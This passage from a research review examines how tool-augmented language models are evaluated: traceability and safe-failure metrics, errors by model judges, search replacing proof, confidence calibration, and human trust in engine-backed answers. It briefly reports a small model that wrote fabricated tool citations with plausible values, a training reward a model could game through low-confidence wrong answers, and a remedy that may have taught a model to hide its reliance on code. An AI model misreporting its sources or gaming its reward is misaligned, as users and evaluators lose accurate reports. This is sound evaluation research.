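Some answers were right even though retrieval had failed. On medication questions, the one-round agents had a recall of zero, yet they answered 5% of them correctly without code and 10% with it. Lee, Bach and colleagues attribute such answers to chance, which is especially likely to help with yes-or-no questions. These figures are doubtful, because the reported precision on the same questions is about 16%, and it should also be zero if the agents found none of the needed records. Even so, a system that finds nothing and answers "no" will be right whenever the true answer is "no", and an accuracy test will count that as a success.

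How well a model reads evidence depends partly on how much irrelevant material comes with it, which helps explain why these results seem to conflict with the retail experiment. Choi and colleagues supplied only the relevant evidence in that experiment, and the system almost never misread it. About two-thirds of the records that the best hospital agent retrieved were irrelevant.

### Traceability and safe failure

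*LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a system for managing electricity networks should report a number only if a trusted tool computed it and it passed explicit checks. The paper defines two measures of whether a system follows this rule.

The traceability measure, which they call faithfulness, compares each number in the report with the corresponding engine output. If the report contains K numbers r₁, …, r_K and the engine outputs are z₁, …, z_K, the score is

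(number of cases in which |rₖ − zₖ| ≤ εₖ) / K,

where εₖ is the tolerance for that quantity, such as one cent for a cost. A report with five numbers, four of which match, scores 80%.

The safe-failure rate is the share of runs with a failed check in which the system withholds its numbers and explains the failure. If checks fail in 40 runs and the system does both in 30 of them, the rate is 75%.

A report can score 100% on traceability and still be wrong. In the earlier example of the shop with three parcels, the faulty query returned 250 instead of 150. A model that reports "The total is 250" has copied its only number correctly. *SIMXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges the same limit for its chat system, which explains the predictions of other machine-learning models. More than 91% of the system's responses were faithful to the tool's output, but that output could be incomplete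 or misleading.

The retail experiment shows how common this can be. A model judge compared 16,800 answers from ten models with the evidence that each system had retrieved:

| | Supported by the evidence | Not supported |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 42.0% | 0.9% |
| Wrong | 24.7% | 32.4% |

Support was almost necessary for a right answer, but it was far from sufficient, since 37% of the supported answers were wrong.

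The traceability score also ignores omissions. A report that leaves out an overloaded power line can still score 100% on the numbers it includes. Researchers have to compute the score from the record of tool calls, because the answer may mislead them. In Soni's tests, the small model glm-4-9b made no valid tool calls, but it sometimes wrote "Per" followed by a tool's name and a plausible value.

A high safe-failure rate can be equally misleading, because it leaves out every wrong answer that passes the checks. If a system produces 100 wrong results and abstains on the 10 that its checks catch, its safe-failure rate is 100%, but the other 90 still reach users. *CypherGuard* (2026) describes a system that writes database queries and looks for error messages, empty results and mismatches with the database's structure. *CypherGuard* reports that the system still failed on 270 of 2,348 questions,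 and that a query returning plausible but incorrect data passes all of these checks. A safe-failure rate is therefore useful only alongside the number of wrong answers that the checks missed.

### How reliable are model judges?

Many of these measurements depend on a language model to decide whether an answer is right. A judge can make two kinds of error, which are rejecting right answers and accepting wrong ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how these errors distort a score. If a judge accepts a share s of right answers and a share f of wrong ones, a system with true accuracy A will receive an average score of

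sA + f(1 − A).

With s = 90% and f = 30%, a system that is right half the time scores 60%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 84%. The judge's errors raise the weaker system's score by 10 points and lower the stronger one's by 6, which shrinks the gap between them from 40 points to 24.

If the two rates are known, anyone can reverse the calculation:

A = (score − f) / (s − f).

For the weaker system, this gives (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.50. People have to label a sample of answers to estimate s and f, and the sample size limits the precision of the result. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers labelled, the corrected accuracy in this example would still be uncertain by about plus or minus nine percentage points.

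The judge in *FHIR-AgentBench* was much better. Human reviewers checked 500 of its verdicts and disagreed with 8 of the 331 answers it accepted and 9 of the 169 it rejected. If the sample was random, the judge's error rate is probably between about 2% and 5%. The two kinds of error almost cancelled out, so the judge scored 66.2% of the sample as right and the reviewers 66.4%. But they would not cancel for an agent that was right only 20% of the time, which would score about 23% at the same error rates.

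A poor judge can still have high overall agreement with people. If 90% of the answers are right, a judge that accepts every answer agrees with human reviewers 90% of the time, although it can't detect any errors. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) therefore recommends looking at the difference between s and f, which is zero for such a judge.

A judge may also be too inaccurate to measure the error it is checking for. In *SIMXAI*, the model judge disagreed with the human annotator on about 10% of responses. Only about 6% to 9% of responses were unfaithful to the tool, so the judge's mistakes could outnumber these failures.

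An audit of one system doesn't necessarily apply to another. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a judge's error rates depend on the records it reads, and advises having people check a random sample from the system under test. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) combines model verdicts with random human checks so that the estimate stays valid even if the judges are biased or make the same mistakes. Bad judges only increase the number of human labels needed.

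Judges are much less reliable when they have to name the cause of an error. Shah cites a benchmark on which the best model judge identified the faulty step about 14% of the time. In *Why, Where, How* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 had to list the types of error in 549 faulty database queries without seeing the correct versions. Its list was exactly right for 52.7% of the queries with one error, 8.8% of those with two, and 3.5% of those with three or more. Four-fifths of the queries had more than one error, so a developer who fixed only what the judge found would often still have a faulty query.

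## Whether an answer backed by an engine deserves more trust

A developer can use an answer key to find out which step of a system went wrong. Without one, a user has to judge a single answer by the argument given for it, the system's stated confidence, and any queries or results shown on the screen. An engine can raise accuracy without improving any of these.

### When a search replaces a proof

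Suppose that a, b, c and d are non-negative numbers that add up to 4. How small can the following expression be?

a/(b³ + 4) + b/(c³ + 4) + c/(d³ + 4) + d/(a³ + 4)

The answer is 2/3, which the expression reaches when a = b = 2 and c = d = 0. In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) use this problem to show how access to a code interpreter can change a model's argument. With the interpreter, the model tried a few patterns, ran a numerical search and sampled random points. It found no value below 2/3, so it declared 2/3 the minimum. Without the interpreter, the same model looked for critical points and then examined the boundary, where at least one of the numbers is zero. This second argument, as abridged in the paper, also has a gap, because it mentions only the critical point where all four numbers are equal.

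A complete proof is short. Because b³ − 3b² + 4 = (b − 2)²(b + 1), which is never negative here, b³ + 4 is at least 3b². It follows that a/(b³ + 4) is at least a/4 − ab/12. Treating the other three terms in the same way and adding up shows that the whole expression is at least

1 − (a + c)(b + d)/12.

Since a + c and b + d add up to 4, their product is at most 4, so the expression is at least 1 − 4/12 = 2/3. This argument covers every permitted choice of numbers, not only those tested in the search.

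Fatahi Bayat and colleagues use the term "tool-induced myopia" for cases where a model substitutes search for proof, but not for cases where it uses code for an exact calculation inside a full derivation. To measure the effect, they collected 1,679 competition problems for which GPT-5 judged Python helpful but not sufficient, and tested seven models on 1,000 of them, with and without an interpreter. For correct answers only, GPT-5 then counted the missing steps of a reference solution and judged whether the model had reasoned better with or without the interpreter.

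| Model | Problems on which it used code | Accuracy without and with code | Reference steps missing without and with code | Comparisons won by the version with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 16.4% | 30.0%, 28.7% | 45.7%, 49.9% | 41.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.9% | 24.6%, 27.0% | 48.1%, 49.9% | 45.6% |
| o4-mini | 60.7% | 45.1%, 64.4% | 45.5%, 47.6% | 50.9% |
| GPT-5 | 73.7% | 67.5%, 71.9% | 38.8%, 43.8% | 44.0% |
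| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.3% | 24.3%, 25.1% | 54.2%, 56.6% | 47.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.0% | 45.4%, 45.7% | 40.2%, 40.9% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 99.8% | 28.0%, 40.5% | 50.9%, 52.8% | 58.6% |

In the paper, code raised average accuracy from 37.6% to 43.3%, while the average share of missing steps rose from 45.9% to 48.8%. A separate small model trained to detect faulty steps gave the solutions an average score of 76.7 without code and 71.1 with it.

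The drop in quality is real on these measures but modest. In the abstract of the 2026 conference version, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues report that models without tools win up to 41.5% more often. That figure is a relative difference for GPT-4.1-mini, where the version without code won 58.6% of the comparisons and the version with code won 41.4%.

GPT-4.1-mini is also the hardest case to explain, because it used the interpreter on only about one problem in six. If it had lost every comparison in which it used code and won half of the others, it would have won 41.8%, slightly more than it did. Unless it used code much more often on the problems it solved, the interpreter's output can't explain the whole difference. Having a tool available may change how a model writes even when it doesn't call the tool, or the versions may differ partly by chance. Claude Opus 4 used code on almost every problem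 and won most of its comparisons, while o4-mini won slightly more than half. These two models also gained the most accuracy.

Other results fit the explanation better. For most models, the version with code did worse in the comparisons as it made more tool calls, although harder problems probably need more calls. When Fatahi Bayat and colleagues looked only at problems that both versions had solved, logical errors were more common with code for all seven models, by 0.1 to 6.1 percentage points. Unsupported assumptions were also more common with code for six models, while arithmetic errors were less common for only four.

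Much of this evidence depends on GPT-5, which selected the problems, graded the answers, compared the solutions, counted the missing steps and labelled the errors, and was also one of the models under test. The step-checking model is independent of GPT-5, but its scores are questionable because it rated GPT-4.1-mini highest and GPT-5, the most accurate of the seven models, lowest. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues think such checkers work poorly on long chains of reasoning. They also read 70 solutions and found the problem in 54.3%, but they chose the ten most suspicious solutions from each model, so the figure is a poor estimate of how common the problem is overall.

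They tried two remedies on GPT-4.1. In one, they told the model in a single sentence to treat code results only as hints and to derive the solution by reasoning. This raised the share of comparisons won by the version with code from 45.6% to 52.7%, but lowered its accuracy from 27.0% to 25.1%, which removed most of the benefit of having code.

The other approach was to train the model on pairs of correct solutions, one with proper reasoning and one that a model had rewritten to rely on the code's output. The trained model won 58.2% of its comparisons and missed fewer reference steps. However, its accuracy rose by only six problems in 1,000, to 27.6%, and the step-checker's score fell from 85.9 to 83.3. The rewritten solutions contained phrases such as "a straightforward numerical check shows", so the model may have learned partly to avoid sounding as if it relied on code.

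### When only the number matters

An engineer who wants the minimum of a formula may not need a proof. If 2/3 is right, it is right however the model found it, and marking the model down for missing steps can seem pedantic. For many purposes this objection is fair, especially when the user can easily check the number.

But the number itself can be wrong when a search misses the best value. For example, f(x) = x⁴ − 8x² + 2x has a low point near x = 2 and a deeper one near x = −2. A program that starts at x = 1 and moves downhill ends near x = 1.93 and returns about −12.1, but the true minimum is about −20.1. The program has worked as written, and running it again from the same place will return the same value.

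A search through whole numbers can fail just as badly. The equation x² − 61y² = 1 has solutions in positive whole numbers, but the smallest is x = 1,766,319,049 and y = 226,153,980. A program that tries every y up to a million finds no solution, so a model could easily report that none exists.

Another problem from Fatahi Bayat and colleagues asks for every set of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. Gemini 2.5 Flash used a script to search for such sets, found those starting at 1, 2 and 6, and wrote that this "strongly suggests these are the only solutions". These are the only solutions, but the search could not prove that.

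One inequality would have shown how far the search needed to go. If the smallest number is n, the sum of the two products is at least n(n + 3) + (n + 1)(n + 2), or 2n² + 6n + 2. The third product is at most (n + 4)(n + 5), or n² + 9n + 20. The first expression is larger whenever n is above 6, so a script only needs to check n from 1 to 6. The user may not want to read this argument, but without it neither the user nor the model can check whether the search stopped too soon.

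### How sure the system claims to be

A user who can't follow a derivation might rely on the system's stated confidence. Researchers usually measure whether that confidence is honest by the expected calibration error. They sort the answers into groups by stated confidence, find the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

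ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |average confidence − share right|.

Suppose a system answers 100 questions. It assigns 90% confidence to 60 of its answers, of which 45 are right, and 60% confidence to the other 40, of which 26 are right. Its accuracy is therefore 75% in the first group and 65% in the second, which differs from its stated confidence by 15 and 5 points. Weighting each gap by its group's share of the answers gives a calibration error of 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. A perfectly calibrated system has an error of 0.

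Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, tested how tools affect confidence, using Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. It answered factual questions with and without a search tool, and mathematics problems with and without a code interpreter. The table shows its average confidence in wrong answers, on questions that it got wrong in all three conditions:

| Questions | Tool | No tool | Told to use the tool | Trained to use the tool |
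|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (facts) | Search | 87.9% | 90.1% | 94.8% |
| HotpotQA (facts) | Search | 85.9% | 91.1% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition) | Code | 96.8% | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| AIME 2025 (competition) | Code | 96.8% | 90.4% | 87.9% |
| MATH-500 (mixed difficulty) | Code | 97.1% | 91.3% | 89.0% |

The model became more confident in its wrong answers when it used search and less confident in them when it ran code. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the feedback each tool gives. A faulty program often stops with an error message, while a search nearly always returns something, and the model may take the presence of documents as support for its answer.

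This is encouraging for code interpreters, but the model was still 87% to 89% confident when it was wrong. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the tool, because the search questions were about facts, the code questions were about mathematics, and the two trained versions were trained with different methods. Nobody tested the model with search on the mathematics questions or with code on the factual ones.

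The version trained to use code had high expected calibration errors, however, at about 0.69 on both sets of AIME problems and 0.15 on MATH-500. A model that gives nearly 90% confidence but is right less than 20% of the time would have an error close to the AIME figure. On AIME 2024, a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one 48.9% of the time, no better than chance, so the scores didn't help choose which answers to check. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found somewhat more useful scores in its own tests of AI agents, where stated confidence was also consistently too high but could still help rank answers.

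Training can reduce calibration error. An obvious method gives the model one point for a right answer and subtracts the square of the gap between its confidence and the outcome. But an answer given with zero confidence then earns nothing whether it is right or wrong, so a model can do tolerably well by giving wrong answers with low confidence. When Xuan and colleagues trained the search version this way, its calibration error on Natural Questions fell from 0.528 to 0.091, but its accuracy fell from 43.1% to 22.3%.

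Their own method gives every right answer at least one point and every wrong answer at most zero, and uses confidence only to adjust the reward within those limits. On Natural Questions, it raised accuracy slightly, to 45.5%, with a calibration error of 0.303. For the code version, it lowered calibration error from 0.151 to 0.057 on MATH-500 and from 0.692 to 0.573 on AIME 2024, though overconfidence on the hard problems remained severe.

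### Confidence in an answer to the wrong question

If the benefit comes from error messages making a model less sure, it should disappear when a bad query runs without an error. The query that counted a two-parcel order twice returned 250 with no warning, so nothing in the result would lower anyone's confidence, and the clean run might even raise it.

Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that a program can run and still be wrong, but they did not report confidence separately for such cases. They tested only a code interpreter, but suggest that databases and symbolic solvers should behave the same way because they also return definite results. Gong and colleagues found evidence against this for databases, where a model that reviewed its own queries missed most of the wrong ones.

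To settle the matter, researchers would have to divide the wrong answers into those where a program failed at some point and those where every program ran without errors, then compare the model's confidence in the two groups. The second group matters most to users, because no error message warns them that the answer may be wrong.

### What people notice

Readers might catch an overconfident model's errors themselves. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this on answers from a language model working without a symbolic engine. They showed 125 high-school graduates difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, chosen so that most could follow an explanation but not solve the problem. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment.

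| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

People accepted about half of the wrong answers, whatever they were shown alongside them. Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade readers whether or not the answer is right. Their figures support this for one-sided arguments, but showing the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers without changing acceptance of wrong ones. People accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw arguments on both sides. However, each percentage is based on only about 100 judgments, so a seven-point difference could easily be chance.

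Readers misjudged which explanations helped them. They rated the one-sided argument helpful 83% of the time, more than any other kind of explanation, but accepted the most wrong answers with it. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that showed the evidence for each claim in answers about research papers. Its users reported less trust in the language model than users of an ordinary interface did, but how much they relied on the model did not change significantly. That study did not use a symbolic engine either.

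An older experiment has the opposite limitation, because it used an engine but no language model. LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019), in *When calculators lie*, gave students an on-screen calculator that returned wrong results for some problems. In the first test, these results were 15% too high. For 1994 − 1942, the calculator showed 60 instead of 52, and only 21% of the students who used it for that problem re-entered the calculation or overrode the result. For 6,766 ÷ 12, it showed 648 instead of about 564, and 7% did so.

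LaCour and colleagues then had the calculator add 120% to its answers, so that a grandmother born in 1942 would have been 114 in 1994. Suspicion rose to 61% on the subtraction but only to 15% on the division. Students who were better with numbers were more likely to notice the errors. Offering gift cards for good performance improved mathematics scores but did not make students more suspicious of the calculator. Re-entering a calculation did not help, because the calculator repeated the error, as the altered interpreter did in Yang and colleagues' tests of language models.

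Telling people about a formal guarantee seems to do little for their trust. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, had 520 people imagine investing an inheritance through an online bank. Some read that a mathematical proof guaranteed that the automated adviser would respect their preferences, while others read about a certified adviser, an adviser with no stated guarantee, or a human one. The description had almost no effect on trust. The median investment was €65,000 with the proof, compared with €50,000, but this was only a descriptive difference. Learning whether an investment had succeeded or failed changed people's trust much more, although one result is weak evidence about an adviser. The study tested the effect of a label, and participants had no individual answers to check.

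### Readers with an engine to hand

Carreira, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Help Students Prove Software Correctness?*, come closer to the case in question. Fourteen master's students solved two programming problems in Dafny, a language whose verifier proves that a program meets a formal specification. All of them had the verifier for both problems, but they had ChatGPT for only one. Their average grade was 17.39 out of 20 with ChatGPT and 9.36 without it. (The paper gives the gain as 5.04 points, but its averages and its confidence interval both imply 8.03.)

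Seven students trusted ChatGPT and seven did not. Two of those who trusted it said they could check its suggestions with Dafny, which is a good reason as long as the specification is right. The others who trusted it gave reasons such as that it had fixed their mistakes or that they didn't feel able to do without it. One student scored zero without ChatGPT and 19 with it, but still distrusted it.

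The grades also suggest that a verifier's help is limited when students have to write the specification themselves. With ChatGPT, students averaged 19.52 on tasks that supplied a specification and 15.26 on tasks where they had to write one from an English description. A program can satisfy a faulty specification, so Dafny's approval means less on the second kind of task. Every student had the verifier throughout, so the study can't show whether it helped them tell right suggestions from wrong ones.

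*LeanSide*, the tool that translates students' proofs into Lean, lets a student click on each step and read in ordinary language how the tool interpreted it. A green mark means that Lean has accepted a claim, but the tool also marks every assumption green, because students may assume what they like, so a student who takes green to mean "true" will be misled. The tool's designers argue that users can trust its feedback only after confirming that it translated their reasoning as they meant it. This is the right thing to check, but a student who reads a wrong translation may not notice the error.

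The closest thing to a direct test is a database study, *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (Ipeirotis and Zheng, 2025). The researchers gave 20 people who knew SQL the same 12 questions. Ten used a commercial tool in which GPT-4o wrote the query, and ten wrote their own. Both groups ran their queries on the same engine, and those with the tool could read and edit the SQL before running it.

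The tool's users took 31% less time per question but answered 46% correctly, compared with 64% for those writing by hand. With so few people, this 18-point gap in accuracy could be chance, and it shrinks to 14 points without one session in which the tool kept timing out. The two groups produced about the same number of correct answers per hour, 4.6 with the tool and 4.2 without it.

Of the 65 wrong answers from the tool's users, 34 came from queries that ran normally and returned a plausible result. For example, when asked how many authors are named Adam, four of the ten users submitted a query for any name containing "Adam", which also matched authors such as Douglas Adams, and got 39 instead of 21. All four could have read the faulty condition on the screen. The people who wrote their own SQL also submitted 26 wrong queries that ran normally and returned plausible results, so such errors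 are not unique to language models. Positive remarks that users made while working did not reliably predict a right answer in either group.

A better display may help. Ipeirotis and Zheng cite a 30-person study of SQLucid, a system that explains a query in plain language and highlights how each part relates to the question. Its users completed 85% of their tasks correctly, compared with 56% and 67% for users of two older systems. Their confidence was higher too, at 6.4 out of 7 compared with 3.8 and 5.3. But another study they cite found that users were not significantly faster or more accurate with interactive tools for repairing a query than when they edited the SQL directly.

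Ipeirotis and Zheng did not record the queries as GPT-4o first wrote them, so it is unknown how many errors the users caught before submitting. Their participants could also read SQL, which many users of such tools cannot. None of these studies measured how many wrong answers people accepted when shown the same set of right and wrong answers with and without the engine's record. Palod and colleagues' design could easily be adapted to do this. Half of the wrong answers could come from faithful queries whose results the model misreported, which a careful reader could catch by comparing two numbers. The other half could come from queries like the search for "Adam", where the number in the answer matches the engine's output.
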